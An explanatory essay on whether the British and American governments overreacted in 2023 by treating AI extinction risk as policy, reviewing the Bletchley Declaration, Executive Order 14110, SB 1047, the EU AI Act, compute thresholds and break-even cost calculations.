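# Was the 2023 Government Turn Toward AI Extinction Risk an Overreaction?

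## How AI extinction risk reached governments in 2023

Between the spring and autumn of 2023, the British and American governments began to treat possible human extinction from artificial intelligence as a policy issue. At the start of the year, the idea was mostly confined to a small circle of researchers, philosophers and company founders. By early November, the British prime minister had quoted a warning about it in a speech, the American vice president had spoken of threats to humanity's existence, and ministers from both countries had met representatives of other governments, including China's, at Bletchley Park, north of London. The shift also included an American executive order and several bills on the most capable AI models. People have argued since about whether it was a policy overreaction, meaning a government response that does more harm than good, judged on what people could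 know at the time.

### The terms

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also covers permanent collapse or loss of human control. If people survived but had no say over what happened to them, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Politicians in 2023 often did not clearly distinguish the two.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It is one of several routes to extinction. A terrorist who used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen could in principle kill everyone without any loss of control.

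A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not be one today. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out promises that companies made that July. The promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning the next generation.

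Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and it partly predicts how good the model will be. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fits a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to a series of small models, where C is training compute, L is the model's error in predicting unseen computer code, and c is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's error, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The report also says that some abilities "remain hard to predict". Governments can therefore write a compute threshold into law in advance, above which a legal duty applies, but they will have only a rough idea of what a model above it will be able to do.

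A safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Britain and the United States announced theirs within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later it had about 100 million monthly users. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, and outsiders could easily grasp how much more capable it was. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. But GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from a programming practice site, and it still made up facts. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute, citing competition and safety.

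The first public alarm was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety rules, with outside experts as auditors. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The signatories also called for new regulators, liability for harm and official tracking of large pools of computing power. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author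 of the standard AI textbook, also signed.

The letter's questions covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization", and the word "extinction" does not appear in it. The institute's explanation to its subscribers, by Akhil (2023) in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, covered a wider range of harms, including bias, autonomous weapons, intellectual property theft and environmental damage. No government imposed the moratorium. On the day of the Fortune report, Britain published a white paper in which it promised no new AI legislation for the time being.

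On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, announced that he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He added that Google had behaved responsibly. The pace of AI development had changed his mind. *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (DW, 2023) reports that Hinton told the *New York Times* he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but "Obviously, I no longer think that." Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. On 24 May Altman and the heads of the two other leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in London.

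Six days after that meeting, all three men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other society-wide dangers. In a short preamble, the center, a San Francisco non-profit, said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show concerned experts how many others agreed with them. The statement proposed no policy, which also made it much easier to sign than a call for a moratorium.

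The statement carried weight because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted Hinton and Bengio, whom it described as the two most cited computer scientists, along with writers of standard AI textbooks and professors from Chinese universities. Bill Gates also signed, as did Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. No leader of Meta signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, as DW (2023) noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The statement is good evidence that many senior scientists took the risk seriously in May 2023, but not that there was a consensus, and it gives no probability or date.

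According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the administration of President Joe Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from seven American companies on 21 July. Most of the commitments concerned ordinary product safety, but the companies also agreed to test whether their models could copy themselves, an idea from the literature on loss of control. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* specifically praised this commitment, along with tests for biological and cyber dangers.

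The remaining events took place within eight days. Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. Biden then signed an executive order that, among many other things, required some developers to share safety test results with the government. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) dates the order to 30 October. The summit at Bletchley Park took place on 1 and 2 November.

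### The British change of position

Britain moved furthest in the shortest time, and under one prime minister, so its own documents allow a fairly clean comparison.

The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, is mostly about growth. Ministers set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them. They chose not to put the principles into law at first, because "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements on businesses could hold back AI innovation". They also chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself because, they argued, a chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

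The March white paper illustrates the dangers of AI with everyday examples: deepfake pornography, a biased credit score, a household device that listens too much, an assistant that recommends a dangerous activity it found online, disinformation and automated cyberattacks. It also mentions extreme risk. In a box about a proposed central office for tracking risk, it gives "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger for the government to monitor. The next paragraph of the box explains that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

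Eight weeks later, Sunak met the heads of three AI companies and discussed risks running from disinformation and national security "to existential threats", according to the official record, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). That one phrase shouldn't be given too much weight, because in the same record the government defended the white paper's approach and presented the new Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, partly as a way to improve public services with AI. Safety was one of the taskforce's jobs, but by October Sunak was describing the £100 million simply as funding for AI safety, and as more than any other country had spent.

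Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, read out the extinction statement in full and warned of an extreme case in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely". His government published its own analysis of AI risks the same day, along with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and announced the world's first AI Safety Institute. He also proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

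The institute marked a change in method as well as tone. In March, ministers had wanted to look at how people used AI in hospitals, banks or courts, largely regardless of the underlying model. The institute would examine the models themselves for what they might be capable of, whether used by people or acting without human direction. Taking extreme risks seriously leads to this approach, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is a worry before anyone has put it to any particular use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, responded to the white paper with *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, which listed "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" among the major developments since March.

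Sunak's position on legislation, though, had hardly changed since the white paper. He told the Royal Society that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". In the same speech, he also promised to fund AI, with almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and a further £100 million to speed up the use of AI in finding medical treatments. Ministers placed no new statutory duties on AI companies, so if Britain overreacted in 2023, it did so in what ministers talked about and in the institutions they built.

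### Sunak's caveats and Harris's reply

Sunak hedged his warning heavily. He placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and said some experts thought it would never happen. He did not "want to be alarmist", and said it was not something people "need to be losing sleep over right now". He argued for acting because the possible loss was large and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

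Sunak's hedges did little to improve his reception. Heale (2023) suggested in the *Spectator* that the nickname "Dr Doom" would have suited him at certain points in the speech. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected that he was still giving too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms already under way.

US Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar complaint at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. Her speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which she said people call existential threats because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She called these threats profound and asked for global action on them. She then described an elderly man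 thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and about a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. Her definition of AI safety covered the "full spectrum" of risk, from risks to humanity as a whole to risks to individuals.

The two speeches treated extinction risk differently. Sunak doubted how likely the extreme danger was, but he treated it as a distinct risk of losing control over superintelligent machines. Harris expressed no doubt about likelihood, but she never mentioned loss of control, and she stretched "existential" to cover a cancelled insurance plan, which made extinction one item on a long list. They also differed on legislation. Harris called the July commitments a first step and asked Congress to legislate, arguing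 that without strong oversight some companies put profit ahead of public safety. So "the government turn toward extinction risk" is a fair description of Sunak's position that autumn, but a looser one of the Biden administration's, which addressed extinction alongside consumer protection, civil rights and much else.

### Rival explanations

There are three competing explanations for why governments turned toward AI extinction risk in 2023. They can overlap, since a company may lobby with a warning that happens to be true.

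One explanation is that ChatGPT's sudden fame and frightening headlines made a speculative danger feel close, and that politicians responded to the feeling more than to the evidence. Another is that leading AI companies and well-funded advocates talked up the danger, which made the companies' products sound powerful and steered regulation in a direction that suited them. Defenders of the turn say governments were belatedly recognizing a real danger. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, compared it at the time with pandemics, which had been "not on the public's radar" before COVID-19.

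A fourth view is that governments did far too little. This is the position of the more than 134,000 people who have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

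## What the 2023 and 2024 measures required

The case that governments overreacted rests mainly on five texts: the Bletchley Park summit declaration, President Biden's executive order, a framework for a US licensing law, a California bill and one chapter of the European Union's AI Act. Only the executive order and the AI Act put legal duties on AI companies. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and the EU could not fine a company under that chapter until August 2026. None of the five texts mentions human extinction, although four touch on loss of control over AI.

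### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the declaration on 1 November 2023. British officials promoted it as a "world-first agreement" in a UK government press release (2023). It is a statement of intent that carries no penalties and places no legal obligations on companies. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "resolve" to work together, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and develop safety policies that may differ from country to country. They encouraged AI developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

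Two of the declaration's ten paragraphs refer to loss of control, both mildly. The governments said that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In an earlier paragraph, they called fairness, bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important". Such general wording probably made it easier for 28 governments to agree.

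The summit's other results were voluntary too. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together. China, which had joined the declaration a day earlier, is not on the list. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, and that Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science. Britain's new safety institute had staff and money, but no legal power to demand access to a model.

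### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order had more legal force, though only over a narrow set of companies. He based its main demands on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The term covers broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

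Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, including how they protected it from attack. They had to report who owned and held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected the parameters from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and describe what they had done about any problems the testers found.

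The testing duty was limited. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run none had nothing to report. The order gave the government advance information about models, but it did not make anyone seek permission to train or release one, or stop after an alarming result.

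Biden's officials used training compute to decide who had to report. Until the commerce secretary chose other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so it covered specialised models much smaller than a leading chatbot.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster running at that maximum would need just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of the maximum. Under the two thresholds, the government would therefore learn about both the largest models and the machines that could train them.

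The order contains no penalty for failing to report, so any penalty would have had to come from the Defense Production Act. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

Most of the order is about other things. The section on safety and security takes up between eight and nine of its 36 pages in the Federal Register, and the reporting duties for models and clusters fill roughly one page. Even the safety section covers much that has little to do with frontier models, such as labels for AI-generated images and advice to banks on cybersecurity. Biden asked only for a public consultation and a report on models whose parameters anyone can download, which were a major point of dispute at the time.

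The remaining pages deal with familiar domestic policy. Between five and six cover innovation and competition, including visas for AI specialists and help for small businesses. About five cover the government's own use of AI, including a chief AI officer for each agency. Civil rights take up about three pages, where Biden asked the labor secretary, for example, for guidance on hiring discrimination by federal contractors. Protections for consumers, patients, passengers and students take up about three more, and workers and privacy about one each. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector.

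### The Senate licensing framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the most demanding American proposal of 2023. They led the Senate subcommittee that had heard Sam Altman testify in May. The law firm Akin Gump described their plan in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) on 7 September, almost eight weeks before Biden signed his order.

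The two senators wanted a licensing system under an independent oversight body. In the version published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and companies using AI in high-risk situations such as facial recognition would have to register. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not invoke Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

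The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. By outside estimates, training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold in Biden's order. The senators' framework would therefore have covered a model already in public use, while the order was aimed at the next generation.

Yet the framework contains nothing about extinction or loss of control. Its examples of harm are privacy breaches, civil rights violations, deepfake pornography, child sexual abuse material and election interference. Its "safety brakes" are a person's right to know when AI is making a decision and to have a human review it. Blumenthal and Hawley justified licensing on grounds of consumer protection and national security, not extinction risk.

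The framework was also only a plan, and it sets no compute threshold or fine amount. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted news reports that a bill would follow. The same two senators later proposed compulsory testing for loss of control in a separate bill, which MacKenzie describes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

### California's SB 1047

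California came closest to enacting a law aimed at catastrophic risks. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would only have risen with inflation.

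The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have begun before training. A developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a detailed safety protocol and publish a redacted version of the protocol. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves.

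Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

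Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered the same level of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere did not count. These are disasters, but they are far smaller than extinction, since a $500 million cyberattack with no deaths would qualify.

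Concern about loss of control shaped this bill more than it shaped the other measures. The bill contained the shutdown duty and the category for models acting with little oversight. Its definition of a safety incident also included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the "escape" of a model's parameters, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The safety protocol had to address whether someone could use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

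Only the attorney general could have sued for breaches of these safety duties. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum civil penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a later violation. If that compute had cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages or ordered a company to stop. A court would have asked whether the company took reasonable care, partly by comparing its precautions with those of other developers, so developers would not have had to pay for every harm their models caused.

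### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had strongly resisted it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Newsom's stated reasons concerned the bill's design.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for setting strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model.

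The objection about small models has some force. A compute threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, and the bill had no equivalent of the federal order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data. But that gap supports covering more models, while Newsom's complaint about basic functions supports requiring less of the large ones. He also gave too little weight to the bill's requirement that developers of models above the threshold assess what those models could actually do.

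His point about settings, which is close to the reasoning in Britain's March white paper, applies better to ordinary harms such as biased hiring than to catastrophic ones. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whatever setting its developer intended it for.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress failed to act, provided it was based on evidence. He sympathized with the bill's aim but found the bill badly designed, so his veto doesn't show that he thought the danger was imaginary.

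### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the act became law in 2024. Only the strictest of the general-purpose rules are relevant to extinction risk.

They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This answers part of Newsom's objection, since officials can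 consider capabilities as well as compute for models on either side of the threshold.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what the developers of these models must do. They must test them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. In practice, most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply.

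These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, ten times the largest penalty in the Californian example above. The Commission can also demand access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, or ask it to withdraw the model from the market. But officials prefer to start with technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

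Systemic risk is a very broad category. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, lists major accidents, weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, disinformation and threats to democracy. It also lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the exact phrase used in the Bletchley declaration, and attributes this concern to "international approaches". The non-binding declaration thus influenced the text of a binding law. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The largest harm it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", far short of humanity as a whole.

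### Which models the thresholds covered

A factor of ten separates the European threshold from the American one, and for a time that gap decided whether the world's largest models came under either. A standard approximation allows anyone to check where a model falls if its developer publishes two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

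Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost four times the EU threshold and just over a third of the American one, so the model falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but neither Biden's interim reporting duty nor SB 1047 would have covered it. To reach 10^26 with the same data, Meta would have needed a model with about 1.07 trillion parameters.

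As computing became cheaper, California's additional $100 million cost test would gradually have exempted models that the compute threshold alone would have covered. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, achieves in practice. Training at the 10^26 threshold would then take about 69 million chip-hours. That would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the law would cover the model, but only $97 million at $1.40, which would exempt it.

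Companies rarely publish their training compute, so lists of models trained with more than 10^26 operations depend on outside estimates. These put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26, and Grok 4, released that July, at least as high. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also released in February 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 are probably above 10^26 too.

Grok 3 came out about four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Companies may still have had something to report while the order was in force, since the duty also covered training that was planned or under way. But no chatbot in public use when Biden signed the order is known to have crossed the threshold. The Biden administration was preparing for models that did not yet exist, which explains why the order had so little effect on existing products and why critics thought it speculative.

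### How much of this was about extinction

Several of the measures reached for loss of control without using the term. The table sets the relevant wording beside each text's legal force.

| Text | Legal force for companies | Passages on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None | "Issues of control", mentioned twice |
| Executive Order 14110 | Binding duty to report, until January 2025 | Evasion of human control as one example of a dangerous capability; self-replication as one subject of testing |
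| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | None; a proposal | None |
| SB 1047 | None; vetoed | Shutdown duty, one category of critical harm, parts of the definition of an incident |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Binding since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Control and self-copying in the preamble; neither in the articles on classification and duties |

In Biden's order, the two passages come to about 20 words in 36 pages. That count is a little too strict, because an engineered pathogen could also cause extinction, and the order has about two pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Among other things, Biden wanted federal funding for life-science research to depend on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Even if the whole safety and security section counts as a response to extinction risk, three quarters of the order is about something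 else.

The summit was much narrower than the order. Its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). One of the eight roundtables on the first day was about loss of control, and others dealt with misuse and unpredictable jumps in capability. The agenda gave critics good reason to think that extreme risks were crowding out everyday ones. That complaint is hard to sustain against the order, much of which covers hiring, housing, health care and privacy.

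A word count can also understate how far a worry shaped a policy. Officials who feared extinction and officials who feared a terrorist attack with a thousand deaths would both want to test whether models could help with biological weapons, and a statute can guard against the worst possible outcome without naming it. The clearest trace of the extinction debate is the concern about self-replication, which has little to do with ordinary product safety. Seven companies promised in July 2023 to test for it. Three months later Biden told developers above the threshold to report the results of any such tests, and in 2024 the EU listed the danger in the preamble to its act. Within about a year, a concern first addressed by a voluntary promise had entered two binding texts, though neither made it a reason to forbid a model.

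Sunak's speech and the one-sentence statement he read in it were about extinction, but the legal duties that followed covered reports, tests and security. Only the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

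## How to tell an overreaction from a justified precaution

The fact that AI has not caused human extinction does not show whether governments overreacted in 2023, because hardly anyone on either side expected extinction within three years. A fair judgment has to use a standard that someone could have applied at the time. Under that standard, a measure against a real danger should still count as an overreaction if its burdens outweigh its benefits.

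### Maor's definition

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defined policy overreactions in 2012 as policies that impose "objective and/or perceived social costs without producing objective and/or perceived benefits" (quoted in Meyer, *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, 2016). Read literally, this means that a policy with any benefit, however small, is not an overreaction. Maor fixed this problem in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) by requiring the benefits to be "offsetting".

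The word "perceived" causes more trouble. If perceived costs count, the same law can be an overreaction to the founder of an AI company and a sensible step to her neighbour. Maor accepts this and calls overreaction both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. Counting perceived costs is useful for studying politics, since voters punish governments for the costs they notice. But it is a poor test, because an advertising campaign could turn a sound policy into an overreaction without changing its effects.

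Estimates of even objective costs depend on what the analyst counts. Meyer regards America's "war on terror" as an overreaction and gives two estimates of its cost. The Congressional Research Service estimated $1.6 trillion by counting only US military operations, while an academic project that included wider economic costs put the total at $4.4 trillion. Estimates of the cost of AI rules could differ similarly, depending on whether the analyst counts only the staff a company hires to comply or also the products it releases late.

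Analysts can also go wrong by looking for only one kind of mistake. Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete assessments*, examined 25 articles in which the medical journal *The BMJ* reviewed the British, Canadian and American responses to COVID-19. Less than 1% of the text concerned harm done by the measures, and none of the articles weighed costs against benefits. Reviewers who look only for underreaction will miss overreaction. Critics of AI policy make the same kind of mistake when they count only the costs of regulation.

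A more usable test leaves out perceptions. A government overreacted if the drawbacks of its action outweighed the benefits, judged on what people could know when it acted.

### The hindsight problem

The date matters because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Courts face the same problem in negligence cases. In a review of research on hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs (2012) note that the law in many countries allows courts to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

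Knowing whether a disaster happened can distort our judgment of whether a precaution was excessive or too weak. In 19 cases out of 20, a disaster with a 5% chance of happening won't happen, even if nobody tries to prevent it. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that the 5% estimate was too high, and the precaution may have prevented it.

The Year 2000 computer repairs show how hard it can be to tell an overreaction from a justified precaution. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, either because the repairs had worked or because most of them had been unnecessary. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But those countries used a lot of software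 that foreign suppliers had already fixed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic is an easier case. Meyer classifies the response as an overreaction because the World Health Organization, though it correctly predicted how widely the virus would spread, was too slow to recognise and announce that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. He doesn't rely on the mild outcome. The evidence about severity became available during the outbreak, so it is fair to blame officials for responding to it slowly. A precaution can be reasonable in one month and excessive a few months later if nobody revises it.

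Judging people by what they could have known is also stricter than judging them by what they did know, because a minister who never asked for the evidence cannot plead ignorance. But critics looking back can easily pick out the one warning that came true from the many that did not. Meyer mentions the supposedly plentiful early warnings of the Rwandan genocide, many of which were, on closer reading, too vague or too poorly supported to act on.

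### The break-even calculation

Comparing costs with benefits is harder when the benefit is a small reduction in the chance of something that has never happened. A break-even rule helps, because it turns the problem round and gives the probability at which a measure starts to pay for itself. A measure pays if

probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

The probability is the chance that the disaster happens during the period the measure covers if the government does nothing. The share removed is the fraction of that chance the measure eliminates.

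Suppose, for illustration, that Britain spends £100 million on reducing the risk of extinction. If we count only the deaths of its own 68 million people, at £2 million each, the loss from extinction would be £136 trillion. The Department for Transport values preventing one road death at £1.75 million in 2010 prices, so £2 million is probably low after inflation. The spending is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 7 in 10 million, which is £100 million divided by £136 trillion.

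The calculation only requires people to value small changes in risk, as they do when they buy a safer car, so it doesn't matter that no country could pay £136 trillion, about fifty times Britain's annual output. £100 million is about £1.50 per person, so the rule comes down to whether £1.50 is a fair price for reducing someone's risk of death by 7 in 10 million.

A measure that costs £10 billion, or about £150 per person, would need to reduce the risk by a hundred times as much, about 7 in 100,000. Few measures would remove the whole risk, though, and the probability of extinction needed to justify a measure rises quickly as the share of the risk it removes falls. The table gives the lowest probability at which each measure would break even.

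| Share of the risk removed | Measure costing £100 million | Measure costing £10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 in 1.36 million | 1 in 13,600 |
| 10% | 1 in 136,000 | 1 in 1,360 |
| 1% | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 136 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,360 | 1 in 14 |

Officials therefore need to judge only whether the probability of extinction is above the break-even point. If they knew only that it was between 0.1% and 5%, a £100 million measure that removed 1% of the risk would be worth its cost anywhere in that range. A £10 billion measure with the same effect would be worth its cost only if the probability was above about 0.7%. Experts' estimates in 2023 spanned an even wider range, so the calculation could clearly favour cheap measures while remaining disputed for expensive ones.

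Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, and assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

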